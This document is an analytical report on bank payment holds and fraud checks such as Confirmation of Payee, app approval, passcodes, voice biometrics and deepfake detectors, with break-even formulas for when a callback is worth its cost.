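No one seems to have published a count yet of how often British banks use the power or how many of the payments they held were genuine. The FCA expects banks to record the grounds for each hold, its length and value, and whether the payment went through, which would be enough to estimate the rate of false alarms. But the FCA chose to collect data through its ordinary supervision at first and consult on permanent monitoring later, although some respondents had asked for mandatory monitoring.

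Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) came closest to filling the gap. It was a review of mandatory reimbursement for the Payment Systems Regulator, and the hold power was outside its remit. Frontier surveyed and interviewed payment firms about the friction caused by their fraud controls, but the firms provided no comparable figures on hold rates, false alarms or the number of legitimate payments delayed.

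The interviews suggest that holds have become more common. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had frozen more payments than ever before. Another had also held more payments, but had since become faster at resolving holds and was stopping fewer genuine payments. The additional checks fell mainly on higher-risk payments, such as cryptocurrency purchases and international transfers, and on customers whom firms considered vulnerable. The financial ombudsman reported relatively few complaints about delays, which is mildly reassuring, though many people whose payment arrives two days late never complain formally.

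UK Finance's older figures allow a rough estimate of false alarms. In 2021, about 0.01% of Faster Payments were successful APP scams, while banks' systems raised alerts on 0.04% to 0.2% of payments. UK Finance does not count scam attempts that banks stopped, but if alerts stopped as many scam payments as got through, 75% to 95% of alerts were false alarms. Most alerts would have been correct only if banks stopped at least twice as many scams as they missed, or about ten times as many at the higher alert rate. Most alerts therefore probably concern genuine payments, but those that a fraud analyst clears in ten minutes do little harm.

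The highest published figure for disruption comes from a survey by the UK Cryptoasset Business Council, a trade body, which found that banks were blocking or delaying about 40% of cryptocurrency transactions (Payment Expert, 2026). The council has an interest in a high figure, and the survey combines refusals with delays. Few of these cases can be proper uses of the 2024 power. HM Treasury notes that a bank needs grounds for suspicion in each case, so it can't use the power against a whole category of payments. The survey probably reflects banks' own limits on cryptocurrency payments, which would exist without the regulations.

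Payment Expert also reports, without naming its source, that an estimated 35% of affected customers had switched banks. If that is even roughly right, losing customers may restrain banks more than the duty to pay late fees does.

### Longer holds in Singapore and the United States

Other countries allow much longer holds, but mainly to protect individuals. Under Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, a police officer who reasonably believes that someone is about to send money to a scammer can order banks to restrict that person's accounts for up to 30 days. The officer can extend the order up to five times. The person can apply to use money for legitimate needs such as daily expenses. The Act does not protect a company that is about to pay a false invoice.

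The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises brokers in the United States, lets a broker hold a withdrawal if it reasonably believes that someone is financially exploiting a customer aged 65 or over, or a younger adult whose impairment leaves them unable to protect their own interests. Under Rule 2165, as amended in 2022, the hold can last 15 business days, or up to 55 if the broker's review supports its suspicion and it has reported the matter to a state authority or a court.

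These longer periods suit victims like the 82-year-old in UK Finance's paper, who kept trying to send the money after many conversations with her bank. But a manufacturer that receives false bank details usually needs only one successful callback to the real supplier. Britain's limit of four business days is probably long enough for a company, and a longer one would mainly increase the damage from false alarms.

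The European Union has put more weight on speed. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant euro transfers that arrive within ten seconds, so they must do most of their checks before accepting the order. According to HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the EU has also reached a provisional agreement on new payment services rules, which Britain is monitoring.

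### Whether holds undo the gain from instant payment

The best argument for holds is that criminals often move stolen money before victims notice the theft. UK Finance estimated that in more than 65% of cases, criminals started to move the proceeds within a few minutes to two hours. Its members reported that customers discovered over 99% of frauds a significant time after the payment. By the time a customer complains, the money has usually left the receiving account. If the bank has held the payment, it still has the money, and even a slow investigation can prevent the whole loss.

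UK Finance also argued that fast payments attract fraudsters to a country, noting that scams in Australia had grown as faster payments spread there. This evidence is weaker because Australians also did more of their business online over those years, and UK Finance lists other reasons why fraudsters target Britain, including the English language and widespread online banking.

There is little evidence on how well payment holds work. Frontier Economics found that annual APP fraud losses fell by £73 million after mandatory reimbursement began, while UK Finance recorded a 19% increase in 2025. UK Finance explains that Frontier Economics assigned each fraud to the date of the payment, whereas its own figures use the date the bank closed the case. Neither figure isolates the effect of holds, because the power to hold payments came into force only 23 days after mandatory reimbursement, which itself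 gave banks a reason to stop more payments.

Payment firms object that holds take away the certainty that made instant payments useful. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), Alex Reddish of Tribe Payments, a payment technology firm, warns of late fees, damaged credit records and cash-flow problems for businesses. The duty to cover charges and interest addresses the late fees but not a company's shortage of cash. One firm told Frontier Economics that business payments are typically larger and that stopping them can disrupt payroll, supply chains and property purchases.

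When a bank holds a direct transfer to a shop, the customer who approved it assumes that it has gone through. The shop receives nothing, concludes that the customer has cancelled and keeps the goods, and then the money arrives days later. Firms described this problem to the FCA and asked it to require banks to notify the company that set up the payment of any hold. The FCA declined to do so in its guidance, but is considering the request as part of its wider policy on such payments.

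The objection is much stronger for some payments than for others. A British manufacturer that makes 50,000 domestic payments a year would trigger about 60 alerts at the average rate, and about six of those would take longer than the next business day to resolve if UK Finance's 10% assumption is right. The actual number is probably lower, because most of its payments go to suppliers it has paid many times. Six late invoices a year are a nuisance, but a held payroll, or a held payment on the day a property purchase is due to complete, could cost far more than all six.

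Companies could add to the cost of payment holds by trying to avoid them. If the manufacturer paid every £60,000 invoice six days early in case of a hold, it would give up about £79 in interest on each one at 8% a year, though banks would have stopped almost none of those payments. It costs much less to set up a new payee well before an important payment and ask the bank in advance what evidence it would want.

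Customers have so far kept using instant payments. Frontier Economics reports that the number of Faster Payments rose by 12% in the year after October 2024 and their value by 8%. Holds have therefore not undone the gain from speed for most users, though repeated delays at a small group of businesses would not show up in a national total.

In its July 2026 consultation, HM Treasury asks which payment requirements should move from legislation into the FCA's own rules. If the limit on holds is among them, the FCA could shorten or lengthen it without new legislation. To decide which, it would need the banks' records of genuine payments delayed.

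## Automated checks that could replace phone calls

A payment hold allows time for checking, but somebody usually has to do the checking by phone. A completed callback costs the two companies about $16 in labour in the central estimate, while software can compare a name with an account number in a fraction of a second. Banks and companies have therefore tried to automate the parts of a callback that don't need a conversation.

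When the manufacturer's clerk calls the steel supplier about new bank details, the supplier confirms that it sent the request and that the account is its own. Most automated checks cover only one of these. App approvals, passcodes and voice recognition give evidence about who sent an instruction, while payee-name checks and account validation do so for the account that will receive the money.

| Check | What goes in | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
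|---|---|---|---|
| Payee-name check | Name and account number | The account is in that name | Whether the payer should pay that person |
| Approval in an app or with a key | A signature from an enrolled device | The device's user approved | Whether somebody deceived the user |
| Supplier portal | The supplier's login and new details | Someone with the login made the change | Whether that person works for the supplier |
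| Account validation | Name, account number, often a tax number | The details agree with outside records | Whether the supplier asked for the change |
| Shared passcode | A secret agreed in advance | The caller knows the secret | How the caller learned it |
| Voice recognition | Speech and a stored voiceprint | The voice resembles the customer's | Whether the speech is genuine |
| Deepfake detector | Audio or video | The software found no sign of a fake | Who is speaking |

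### How payee-name checks work

Britain calls its payee-name check Confirmation of Payee, and the European Union calls its version Verification of Payee. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) lists four possible results: match, close match, no match, and verification not possible. After a close match, the payer sees the name on the account and can correct a typing error. The payer then decides whether to send the money.

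The check is free to payers in the EU and adds almost no delay. Luxembourg's system responded in an average of 149 milliseconds, according to Chronicle.lu's *Verification of Payee System Successfully Implemented by Luxembourg Banks*. The main cost to a company comes from results other than a match. The table compares figures from *Verification of Payee*, by Cazenave and Hollette of the French bank Natixis, with early results from *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, by Luxembourg's banking association, ABBL.

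| Result | Cazenave and Hollette, December and January | ABBL, first results |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 66% | 60% |
| Close match | 13% | 19% |
| No match | 19% | 14% |
| No answer or not possible | 2% | 7% |

Nearly all the "no match" results must be false alarms. The *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) from OSMP, the French observatory for payment security, gives percentages that imply about 6.4 billion transfers in 2025, of which roughly 290,000, or one in 22,000, were fraudulent. If 19% of transfers produced "no match", only about one warning in 4,200 would correspond to a recorded fraud, even if every fraud triggered a warning. Recorded fraud leaves out attempts that a warning stopped, but there would have to be about two thousand of those for every completed fraud for most warnings to be correct.

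Many mismatches arise because companies use trade names, abbreviations or acronyms. Cazenave and Hollette point out that a payer can copy the name exactly from the supplier's official bank-details document and still get a mismatch, because the name on that document sometimes differs from the name in the bank's records. They recommend checking a VAT number instead, since it leaves less room for interpretation. The system can already carry VAT numbers, according to KPMG's *Verification of Payee* (2025), but companies would have to collect them and banks would have to agree to check them.

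Suppose the manufacturer checks 1,000 new or changed accounts in a year and gets the French results. If it called only the 340 suppliers whose details didn't fully match, it and its suppliers would together spend about $5,400 on callbacks instead of $16,000. But skipping the other calls is safe only if a match is good enough evidence, and criminals are already learning how to get a match. Chrystel-Anne Pomel, anti-fraud coordinator at Natixis, describes fraudsters who tell a company that the check works better for individuals and ask it to name the supplier's chief financial officer as the payee. A criminal could also register a company with a name close to the supplier's.

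The check also misses many business payments. Companies often send their bank a file containing hundreds of payments, and most of Natixis's corporate clients were still assessing how to use the check on such files. The French percentages therefore come mainly from consumers and single payments. At the same 19% rate, a file of 300 payments would leave a clerk with 57 names to investigate. OSMP notes that the check may also be unavailable for international transfers and payments in foreign currencies, so it would have done little for Fideuram, whose money went mainly to China and Hong Kong.

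### Whether name checks reduce fraud

Britain has the longest record with name checks. More than 320 organizations offer Confirmation of Payee, and they make over 2 million checks a day, according to the PSR's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week*. The regulator calls the service a significant success but doesn't estimate how much fraud it prevented. According to Vixio, the regulator had earlier concluded that the first phase reduced misdirected payments and prevented an even larger rise in APP scams. Frontier Economics evaluated only mandatory reimbursement and the publication of banks' fraud data, so the £73 million fall in losses it found doesn't measure the effect of the name check.

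The most useful evidence is still UK Finance's figures, which show that diverted payments fell as the check spread. The other warnings that banks introduced in those years could also have caused the fall.

The EU's record is too short to judge because banks only had to offer the check from 9 October 2025. French losses from frauds that manipulated the customer into making an online bank transfer rose from €244 million in 2024 to €376 million in 2025 (Beau and Lasalle, 2026, *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*), but the value of instant transfers in France also more than doubled in 2025. The first full year of data with the check in place will be 2026.

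A Latvian survey offers little evidence about fraud. In Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service*, 68% of people had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Fraud is far too rare to explain a third of the population, so most of these people had probably mistyped a number or seen a harmless difference in a name.

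Banks can also check whether other banks have reported the receiving account. Since May 2026, French banks have shared a national file of accounts reported for suspected fraud. The file can flag an account that passes a name check, but it can't catch an account on its first fraudulent payment.

### Approval in an app or with a cryptographic key

A customer can approve payments in a banking app after enrolling a phone, which stores a secret cryptographic key. The bank sends the payment details to the phone, the customer unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the approval with the key. An impostor with a perfect copy of the customer's voice cannot produce that signature. Passkeys use the same method for logging in. They work only with the genuine website, and the user has no code to read out to a caller.

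Hong Kong offers the clearest before-and-after result. In late 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the banking regulator, required approval on an enrolled device as the default for online card payments, replacing codes sent by text. Card issuers have since reported that fraud rates have fallen by nearly 80%, according to Fintech News Hong Kong. These self-reported figures cover card purchases, and results for supplier payments may differ. HKMA's *E-Banking Security ABCD* (2025) now lists "Authenticate In-App" first among its four headings for banks. HKMA (2025) had earlier encouraged banks to consider extending its consumer protections to business customers.

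French banks and shops were due to begin introducing app approval for phone orders in the second half of 2026. When a customer reads out a card number over the phone, the shop will be able to request approval, usually through the customer's banking app, instead of trusting the conversation. In 2025, fraud on French phone and mail orders came to €322 per €100,000 spent, compared with €85 for internet card payments with strong authentication. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the purchases. Some payments go through 3-D Secure, the protocol for authenticating internet card payments, but are exempt from strong authentication. Fraud on these was only €52 per €100,000, presumably because banks exempt payments that already look safe. The rate for exempt payments outside 3-D Secure was several times as high, according to Beau and Lasalle.

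A 30-second approval costs about 73 cents of a finance director's time, at $87.69 an hour. Enrolling people and replacing lost phones costs more, and criminals can attack those steps. If a criminal calls with a cloned voice and persuades the bank to enrol a new phone, they get a valid key. The fraud rate on French mobile payments fell by 43% in 2025, and OSMP attributes the decline directly to better identity checks at enrolment.

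Weaker alternatives can also undo the benefit of a strong key, because a thief can attack whichever method is easiest. In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren list brokers, including Vanguard, Robinhood and Wells Fargo, that support passkeys but still allow less secure methods. Japanese regulators required securities firms to make passkey-based authentication compulsory by 1 July 2026.

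Even a compulsory key doesn't protect a customer who is tricked into using it. In the most common French manipulation fraud, the caller poses as a bank adviser and tells the victim that approving payments in the app will cancel them. The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* describes a European finding that strong authentication deters fraud less on credit transfers than on cards. According to ABBL, most fraudulent credit transfers in the EU, by value, now result from manipulating the payer.

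OSMP asks banks to show the amount, the payee and a warning that approval is irrevocable, with a clear option to refuse. It also suggests that banks consider using data from the phone to check whether the customer is on a call while approving an unusual payment. That could catch a fraudster who stays on the line to coach the victim, but it would also flag a manager discussing a genuine payment with a colleague.

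To guard against cloned executives, a company can require the director who supposedly ordered a payment to sign it with their own key, so that a cloned voice is no longer enough. Signatures from only the clerk and the finance manager don't provide this protection, because a fake director may have deceived them both. Fideuram would have needed a system shared with its parent company, Intesa, since the order supposedly came from Intesa's chief executive.

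### Supplier portals and account validation

A supplier portal is a website where the supplier logs in and changes its own bank details, so the payer's staff no longer act on emailed requests. The payer pays to build or rent the portal and to help suppliers register, but saves clerks' time on each change. A password alone is weak protection because a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox can often request a reset link. A passkey is stronger, as long as the portal doesn't let users replace a lost one by email.

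Replacing callbacks with customer portals may not save the supplier any time. If a steel supplier with 200 customers changed banks, it would need about 33 hours to update 200 separate portals at ten minutes each, compared with about 27 hours to answer 200 callbacks at eight minutes each. A portal that many customers share would need only one update, but one stolen login could then redirect payments from all of them.

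Account-validation services compare a name and account number, and often a tax number, with bank or company records. They can check a whole file of suppliers long before any payment is due, which gives staff time to resolve mismatches. The EU rules require a name check only when somebody starts a payment. Cazenave and Hollette report strong demand from treasurers for checks on entire supplier files, and say that banks and other firms are exploring commercial services to meet it.

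There seems to be no published average price for these services, but a company can estimate how much labour they would save. If the manufacturer handled 1,000 changes a year and validation safely replaced half the callbacks, it would save about $5,500 of its own staff's time. If the service cost more than that, including the work of connecting it to the payment software, it would have to prevent enough fraud to cover the difference. The savings would be smaller if many suppliers had recently changed their names or opened their accounts in the name of a parent company, since a clerk would still have to investigate those cases.

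### Shared passcodes

A passcode is a secret that both parties agree on in advance and keep out of email. In AFP's survey, 42% of organizations use passcodes for wire transfers, while 94% make callbacks. Among users, 78% rate passcodes effective or very effective, compared with 94% for callbacks.

The Ferrari executive who asked about a book was improvising a passcode. A passcode agreed in advance works even between people who have never met, but it shows only that the caller knows the secret. An impostor could call the supplier, pose as the manufacturer and ask for the passcode, then call the real manufacturer and use it to pose as the supplier. Using a different code in each direction prevents this, and asking for only two or three characters of the code limits what an eavesdropper learns.

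Speaking a passcode takes seconds, but agreeing on one safely requires a meeting or a call to a number already on file, which costs about as much as a callback. Setting up passcodes for 1,000 suppliers would therefore cost roughly $16,000, and the company would have to replace some passcodes whenever staff left. A passcode would not be worth setting up for a supplier that changes banks once in ten years. Passcodes are much better suited to a dozen executives and treasury staff who regularly order urgent transfers.

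### Voice recognition as a bank password

Many banks let customers identify themselves by voice. Software turns a recording from an enrolment call into a mathematical description called a voiceprint, and the bank treats later calls as genuine if the voice is similar enough. This adds almost no time to a call. If a bank receives 10 million calls a year and security questions take 45 seconds longer than voice recognition, switching to security questions would add 125,000 hours of staff time a year, or about $3.75 million at $30 an hour.

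Voice recognition used to look like a security improvement as well as a convenience. In a press release, HSBC UK (2020) credited its system with stopping £208 million of attempted fraud between January and October 2020. In 2021, US regulators listed voice biometrics as an example of stronger call-centre security, according to Biometric Update's *US financial regulators cite biometrics in urging stricter customer authentication*.

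American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better* reports that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprint authentication. It also reports that banks were rethinking how far they could rely on biometrics. Singapore's financial regulator recommends that banks test whether a live person is present and regularly attack their own systems with simulated deepfakes, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS sounds the alarm on deepfake dangers for FIs*.

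The retreat from voice biometrics is clearer among technology suppliers than among banks. Amazon stopped accepting new customers for its Voice ID service in May 2025 and scheduled support to end on 20 May 2026. Google removed references to its equivalent product in July 2025, according to *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating* (Mitchell, 2025).

Voice cloning may not be the only reason Amazon decided to end support for voice biometrics. A consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* blames Amazon's lack of expertise and investment. Microsoft has since moved in the opposite direction. Its *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) announces a preview of voice authentication for 31 August 2026. The feature can combine the voiceprint with a one-time password.

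Several large firms still offer customers voice verification. Lloyds Bank says in *Voice ID* that customers who enrol won't need to remember extra security information, and Fidelity says its version replaces PINs and passwords on calls. Schwab argues that deepfakes may deceive the human ear but are "no match for sophisticated technology". NatWest is also keeping its voice and face checks, but since May 2026 its legal basis for using the data has been "legitimate interests" instead of customers' consent, according to Identity Week's *NatWest to change biometric data rules for online banking users*.

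British telephone banking fraud halved in 2025, and UK Finance partly credited voice recognition, which gives Schwab's argument some support. But a low rate of successful fraud doesn't show that voiceprints would withstand a determined attack with a good clone. A bank can keep much of the convenience and lower the risk by accepting a voiceprint for balance enquiries but requiring approval in an app before any money moves.

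Replacing a voiceprint also requires an alternative that customers can use. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6199715* describes a case in which Santander removed voice recognition from a customer's account in 2025. She then got into telephone banking with a security code, but had difficulty getting through again a few months later.

A verified business name on a customer's screen identifies a legitimate caller but doesn't prevent impersonation once the call connects (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). In Britain, customers who suspect a scam can dial a short number, 159, to reach their bank. France is studying a similar number, according to OSMP's *À l’occasion de son dixième anniversaire, l’Observatoire salue la maîtrise globale* (2026). A number that everybody knows would make callbacks quicker because customers wouldn't have to search for one they could trust.

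### Software that detects synthetic voices and video

A deepfake detector analyses sound or images for traces of synthesis and produces a score. It doesn't identify the speaker, so a human mimic or a stranger speaking in his own voice could pass. Its main advantage over a passcode is that the other party doesn't have to set anything up.

Independent test results from real calls would be the best evidence, but none appear to be public. Biometric Update's *How a global bank mitigates contact center deepfake threats* promotes a case study in which the seller, Reality Defender, claims its detector was 99.99% accurate at an unnamed bank. Accuracy is a poor measure when fakes are rare. If one call in 10,000 were fake, software that labelled every call genuine would also be 99.99% accurate.

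A buyer needs to know what share of fakes the software catches and what share of genuine calls it flags. Suppose a bank receives a million calls, 100 of which use a cloned voice, and the detector catches 90 of those 100. If it also flags 1% of genuine calls, staff will face about 10,000 false alarms, or 111 for each clone it catches. At $6 for each follow-up call, those false alarms would cost about $60,000. A false-alarm rate of 0.01% would reduce the number of false alarms to about 100.

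Users' opinions are mildly encouraging. In AFP's *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026), 17% of organizations reported using AI against payment fraud, and 45% of those said it had improved their detection of deepfakes. That is only about 36 respondents, and they may not know how many fakes their software missed. Others said that cost, immature technology and reliance on existing controls or banks had discouraged them from adopting AI.

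### The ACH rules: moving the check into banks' software

The ACH network carries batches of payments between US bank accounts, including wages and supplier invoices. Nacha, which writes the network's rules, now requires banks and companies to monitor payments for fraud. AFP describes the requirement as risk-based, proactive detection of schemes such as business email compromise.

Since 20 March 2026, all banks that send ACH payments have had to monitor them, as have large companies and processors that originate payments. Large receiving banks have had to monitor incoming credits since the same date. These duties extended to the remaining companies, processors and receiving banks on 22 June. The rules also introduced standard "PAYROLL" and "PURCHASE" labels, which monitoring software can compare with an account's usual activity.

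Including the receiving bank is probably the most useful part. The manufacturer's clerk sees only an account number, but the receiving bank can see that the account opened last week, belongs to a student and has never received more than $500. An $80,000 payment from a steel buyer would look very odd there. No conversation with the payer could supply this evidence, and a computer can check it for every payment.

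The rules don't add a payee-name check to ACH. They are "risk-based," so each firm decides how closely to look at a payment, and two banks could treat the same $80,000 payment differently. The software will also raise false alarms that people will have to investigate. AFP advises treasurers to ask their banks about pricing and changes to payment origination, so some of the cost may reach companies even if their own clerks do less work.

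The effect of the ACH rules has not been measured yet. Among organizations that experienced fraud, the share reporting that email fraudsters had used ACH credits fell from 50% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, before the rules took effect, so comparing 2026 with 2024 would exaggerate their benefit. Wire transfers remained the most common method in 2025, at 49%. The ACH rules don't cover them, so criminals whose ACH payments fail could ask for a wire instead.

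### Why a deceived employee can pass every check

Suppose the manufacturer uses both a compulsory cryptographic key and a payee-name check. A fraudster takes over the steel supplier's email and asks for payment to a new account. The clerk enters the supplier's real name, and the check exposes the fraud because the name doesn't match the account. The name check works here because the clerk knew whom the company meant to pay before the fraudster became involved.

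Name matching and signed approvals can both work correctly and still let a fraudulent payment through. Suppose a thief uses a deepfake of the chief executive to order a payment for a secret acquisition, and supplies the name "Northern Holdings" with the account number. The thief's account belongs to a company with that name, so the names match. The clerk and the finance manager sign with their own keys, so the signatures are valid, and the payment goes to the account they intended.

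A check needs to establish whether the chief executive gave the order. A callback to the number on file can do this, and so can a signature from the chief executive's own device, but not a signature from someone who only passed the order on, as Fideuram's chairman did. Monitoring software might also flag Northern Holdings as an unusual payee, but it can't establish whether the acquisition exists, because a genuine first payment in a confidential deal also looks unusual.

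### Fixed costs and the problem of getting both sides to join

Much of the cost of an automated check comes before anybody uses it. Banks in Luxembourg had only 18 months to prepare for the EU name check and met significant technical challenges, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee successfully implemented across Luxembourg’s financial sector* (2025). A simple formula shows how the cost falls with use:

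Cost per check = annual fixed cost ÷ number of checks + average cost of handling the result

Britain makes 2 million checks a day, or about 730 million a year, so every £10 million of annual fixed cost adds only 1.4p to each check. Small banks can share the cost instead of building their own systems. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, runs a service for banks at home and abroad that handled 57.4 million requests in its first five months.

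The cost of handling results doesn't fall in the same way. If 19% of a company's checks return "no match" and a clerk spends six minutes on each of those, the labour averages about 69 cents per check, far more than the computing is likely to cost. Better supplier records would reduce that figure more than a faster system would. Likewise, the running costs of detectors and monitoring software depend largely on false alarms.

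Automated checks are hardest to spread when both the payer's bank and the recipient's bank must take part. If half of all banks joined a voluntary name-check scheme and payments were spread evenly across all banks, only a quarter of payments would have a member at each end. At 90% membership, the scheme would cover 81% of payments. Early members therefore pay nearly the full cost for a small part of the benefit, so each bank has a reason to wait for the others.

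Regulators solved this problem for name checks by making banks join. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports more than 2,700 participants in the EU scheme within six months of its launch. Portals and passcodes also require work from the supplier, but no comparable rule makes a steel supplier register on a customer's portal or agree a passcode. A callback only requires somebody to answer the phone, which probably helps explain why more than twice as many companies use callbacks as passcodes.

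Even when banks are required to join a name-checking scheme, companies still have work to do. To check a file of 300 payments, a manufacturer needs software that can send the names, receive the results and stop the doubtful payments without delaying the rest. It also has to decide who will investigate mismatches and whether to hold back the suppliers' money until they are resolved.

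## When a check is worth its cost

A $10 callback that could prevent a $50,000 fraud is worth making only if fraud is common enough among the requests the company checks. A short formula gives the minimum rate.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the manufacturer receives a request to send L dollars to a new account, and the chance that the request is fraudulent is p. A check stops a share e of frauds. Without it, the company would recover some of the stolen money and lose a share u. Checking therefore saves p × e × u × L on average. It costs c whether or not the request is genuine, so it pays when:

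p × e × u × L > c

Dividing both sides by e × u × L gives the break-even fraud rate, the share of requests that must be fraudulent for the check to save as much as it costs:

Break-even fraud rate = c ÷ (e × u × L)

With L = $50,000, e = 0.8 and u = 0.7, the check saves an average of $28,000 per fraudulent request. If it takes $10 of the payer's time, it breaks even when 1 request in 2,800 is fraudulent. Adding $10 of the supplier's time raises the break-even rate to 1 in 1,400.

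| Amount at risk | Counting the payer's $10 | Counting $20 for both companies |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 14 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 140 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1,400 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 28,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

The $50,000 is at the low end of the average amounts criminals have recently requested. *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 3rd Quarter 2025* (2025), from APWG, an industry group that tracks phishing, puts the average wire request in BEC attacks at $83,099 in the second quarter of 2025 and $48,115 in the third. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts it at $61,732. The payer's $10 is close to the central estimate for a callback, while the supplier's $10 is about twice the central estimate for the supplier. The values of e and u are guesses. Fideuram, for example, recovered more than half its money, so its u was about 0.4. Halving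 either value doubles the break-even rate.

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives a simpler version of the rule for banks. It assumes that an investigation always stops a fraud and that a missed fraud costs the full amount of the transfer, so a bank should investigate when the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of investigating divided by that amount. In the paper's example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs €100 on average and investigating costs €10, so the bank should investigate even though the transfer is probably genuine. To apply the rule, a bank needs an estimate of the probability of fraud, not just a score that ranks payments by suspicion.

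Human review of very small payments can cost far more than the money it protects. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, on a system where the median payment was 0.7 cents. At an assumed $1 per review, it reports a cost of $138 to protect $18 of payments. It proposes having a person examine an agent once enough evidence has built up, instead of examining each payment. Similar reasoning favours checking a supplier's account details when they change over checking every payment to that supplier.

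### Checking changes instead of payments

Suppose the manufacturer makes 50,000 payments a year and handles 1,000 new or changed accounts. Two of those 1,000 are fraudulent requests to change an account, each putting $50,000 at risk. Calling about every new or changed account costs $10,000 and saves $56,000 on average. Calling before every payment costs $500,000 and saves hardly any more, because the other 49,000 payments go to accounts the company has already verified.

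A change also puts more money at risk than the next invoice. If the manufacturer pays a small supplier $500 a week and the supplier takes ten weeks to complain, a false change costs $5,000. The break-even rate falls from 1 in 28 to 1 in 280, so a limit based only on the size of the next invoice would leave out changes that are worth a call.

There seems to be no published figure for the share of change requests that are fraudulent. If each fraud costs $50,000, a company with 1,000 changes a year breaks even on callbacks if it receives one fraudulent request every 2.8 years. A company with 20 changes a year needs only one in 140 years. More than half of the companies in AFP's survey encountered BEC in 2025. Many of those attacks did not involve a change of bank details, but the overall rate of attacks is well above the break-even rate.

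For ordinary payments, by contrast, the rule makes a $10 check worth its cost only on amounts above about $179,000, assuming one fraud in 10,000 payments, roughly the Irish rate. The threshold is even higher for routine payments to verified accounts, because they are safer than the average payment.

### What a delay really costs

If a callback makes a $50,000 payment one day late, the supplier loses about $11 in interest at 8% a year. Adding that to the $20 of labour would raise the break-even rate from 1 in 1,400 to about 1 in 900. But the manufacturer keeps the $50,000 for an extra day. If it also earns 8% on its cash, it gains the $11 that the supplier loses, so the interest is a transfer and the two companies together lose nothing from the delay. If the manufacturer earns only 4%, about $5.50 of the interest is a real loss to the pair, and the break-even rate is about 1 in 1,100.

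Mistaking the transfer for a cost matters most with large payments, because interest grows with the amount and the cost of a phone call does not. If all the interest counted as a cost, a one-day delay would not be worth imposing at a fraud rate below about 1 in 2,600, even on a $10 million payment.

Labour is a real cost because the clerk could have spent the time on other work. A missed deadline that stops a production line is also a real cost, since nobody gains the lost output. Unpredictable delays can also lead a supplier to hold more cash. If it keeps an extra $200,000 in a deposit account paying 3% instead of buying a machine that would have returned 8%, it gives up $10,000 a year. Such knock-on costs may be uncommon. Frontier Economics found that stronger British fraud controls had increased friction in some cases, but it found limited evidence of material wider harm to consumers or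 businesses.

Stolen money is also, strictly speaking, a transfer, as Herley (2009) points out in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. Criminals gain what victims and banks lose, while the time people spend on precautions is lost to everyone. The break-even rule leaves out the thief's gain. Most people would accept that choice, but it means that the "saving" from a callback is money kept from criminals rather than new wealth.

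### False alarms and tired staff

Some checks also stop genuine payments. If a is the share of genuine requests that a check wrongly stops, and f is the cost of each false alarm, the rule becomes:

p × e × u × L > c + (1 − p) × a × f

If 2% of callbacks wrongly hold up a genuine payment, and each mistake costs $500, false alarms add about $10 to the cost of every check. That doubles the payer's break-even rate to 1 in 1,400.

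In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) include a similar cost in the system Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. They argue that if Amazon only multiplied an order's price by its chance of fraud, it would investigate almost every expensive order and delay good customers. Their formula also counts the profit lost when Amazon investigates an honest order. With a 10% profit margin, Amazon should pass any order with less than a 10% chance of fraud, whatever its price. A callback completed before the due date loses no sale, so checking is worthwhile at much lower fraud rates. A bank hold that makes a property purchase collapse is closer to Amazon's case, because a sale is lost.

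Herley used the same kind of arithmetic to argue that people are rational to ignore much security advice. A precaution is worthwhile only if its burden is smaller than the reduction in the chance of harm multiplied by the size of the harm. At the time, phishing caught about 0.37% of users a year. If each victim spent ten hours clearing up, the average user lost 2.2 minutes a year. Reading web addresses carefully for one minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long as it would save even if it stopped all phishing.

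Callbacks on changed accounts easily pass Herley's test. The users he described had to take precautions every day against small losses that banks usually refunded, whereas the clerk calls only when an account changes, which is uncommon, and the call protects a large sum. Asking everyone to look for fakes does much worse on the same test. If 1,000 office employees each spent a minute every working day examining messages and voices, the labour would cost about $152,000 a year, more than twice the $70,000 that the manufacturer would lose if both frauds succeeded.

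Herley also warns against justifying precautions by the worst case. If the manufacturer used Arup's $25 million as L, the break-even rate would be 1 in 1.4 million, which would justify a call about almost anything. L should be the average loss, which is hard to estimate when a few huge frauds account for much of it. A company that has seen only small frauds in five years may well set L too low.

Checks also use up people's limited attention. Herley found no evidence that browser warnings about security certificates had ever saved a user from harm, and people who keep seeing false warnings learn to click past them. Payee-name checks carry the same risk because many of their mismatches are harmless. In a survey reported in Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings*, only 24% of people would recognise "no match" as a sign of a possible scam.

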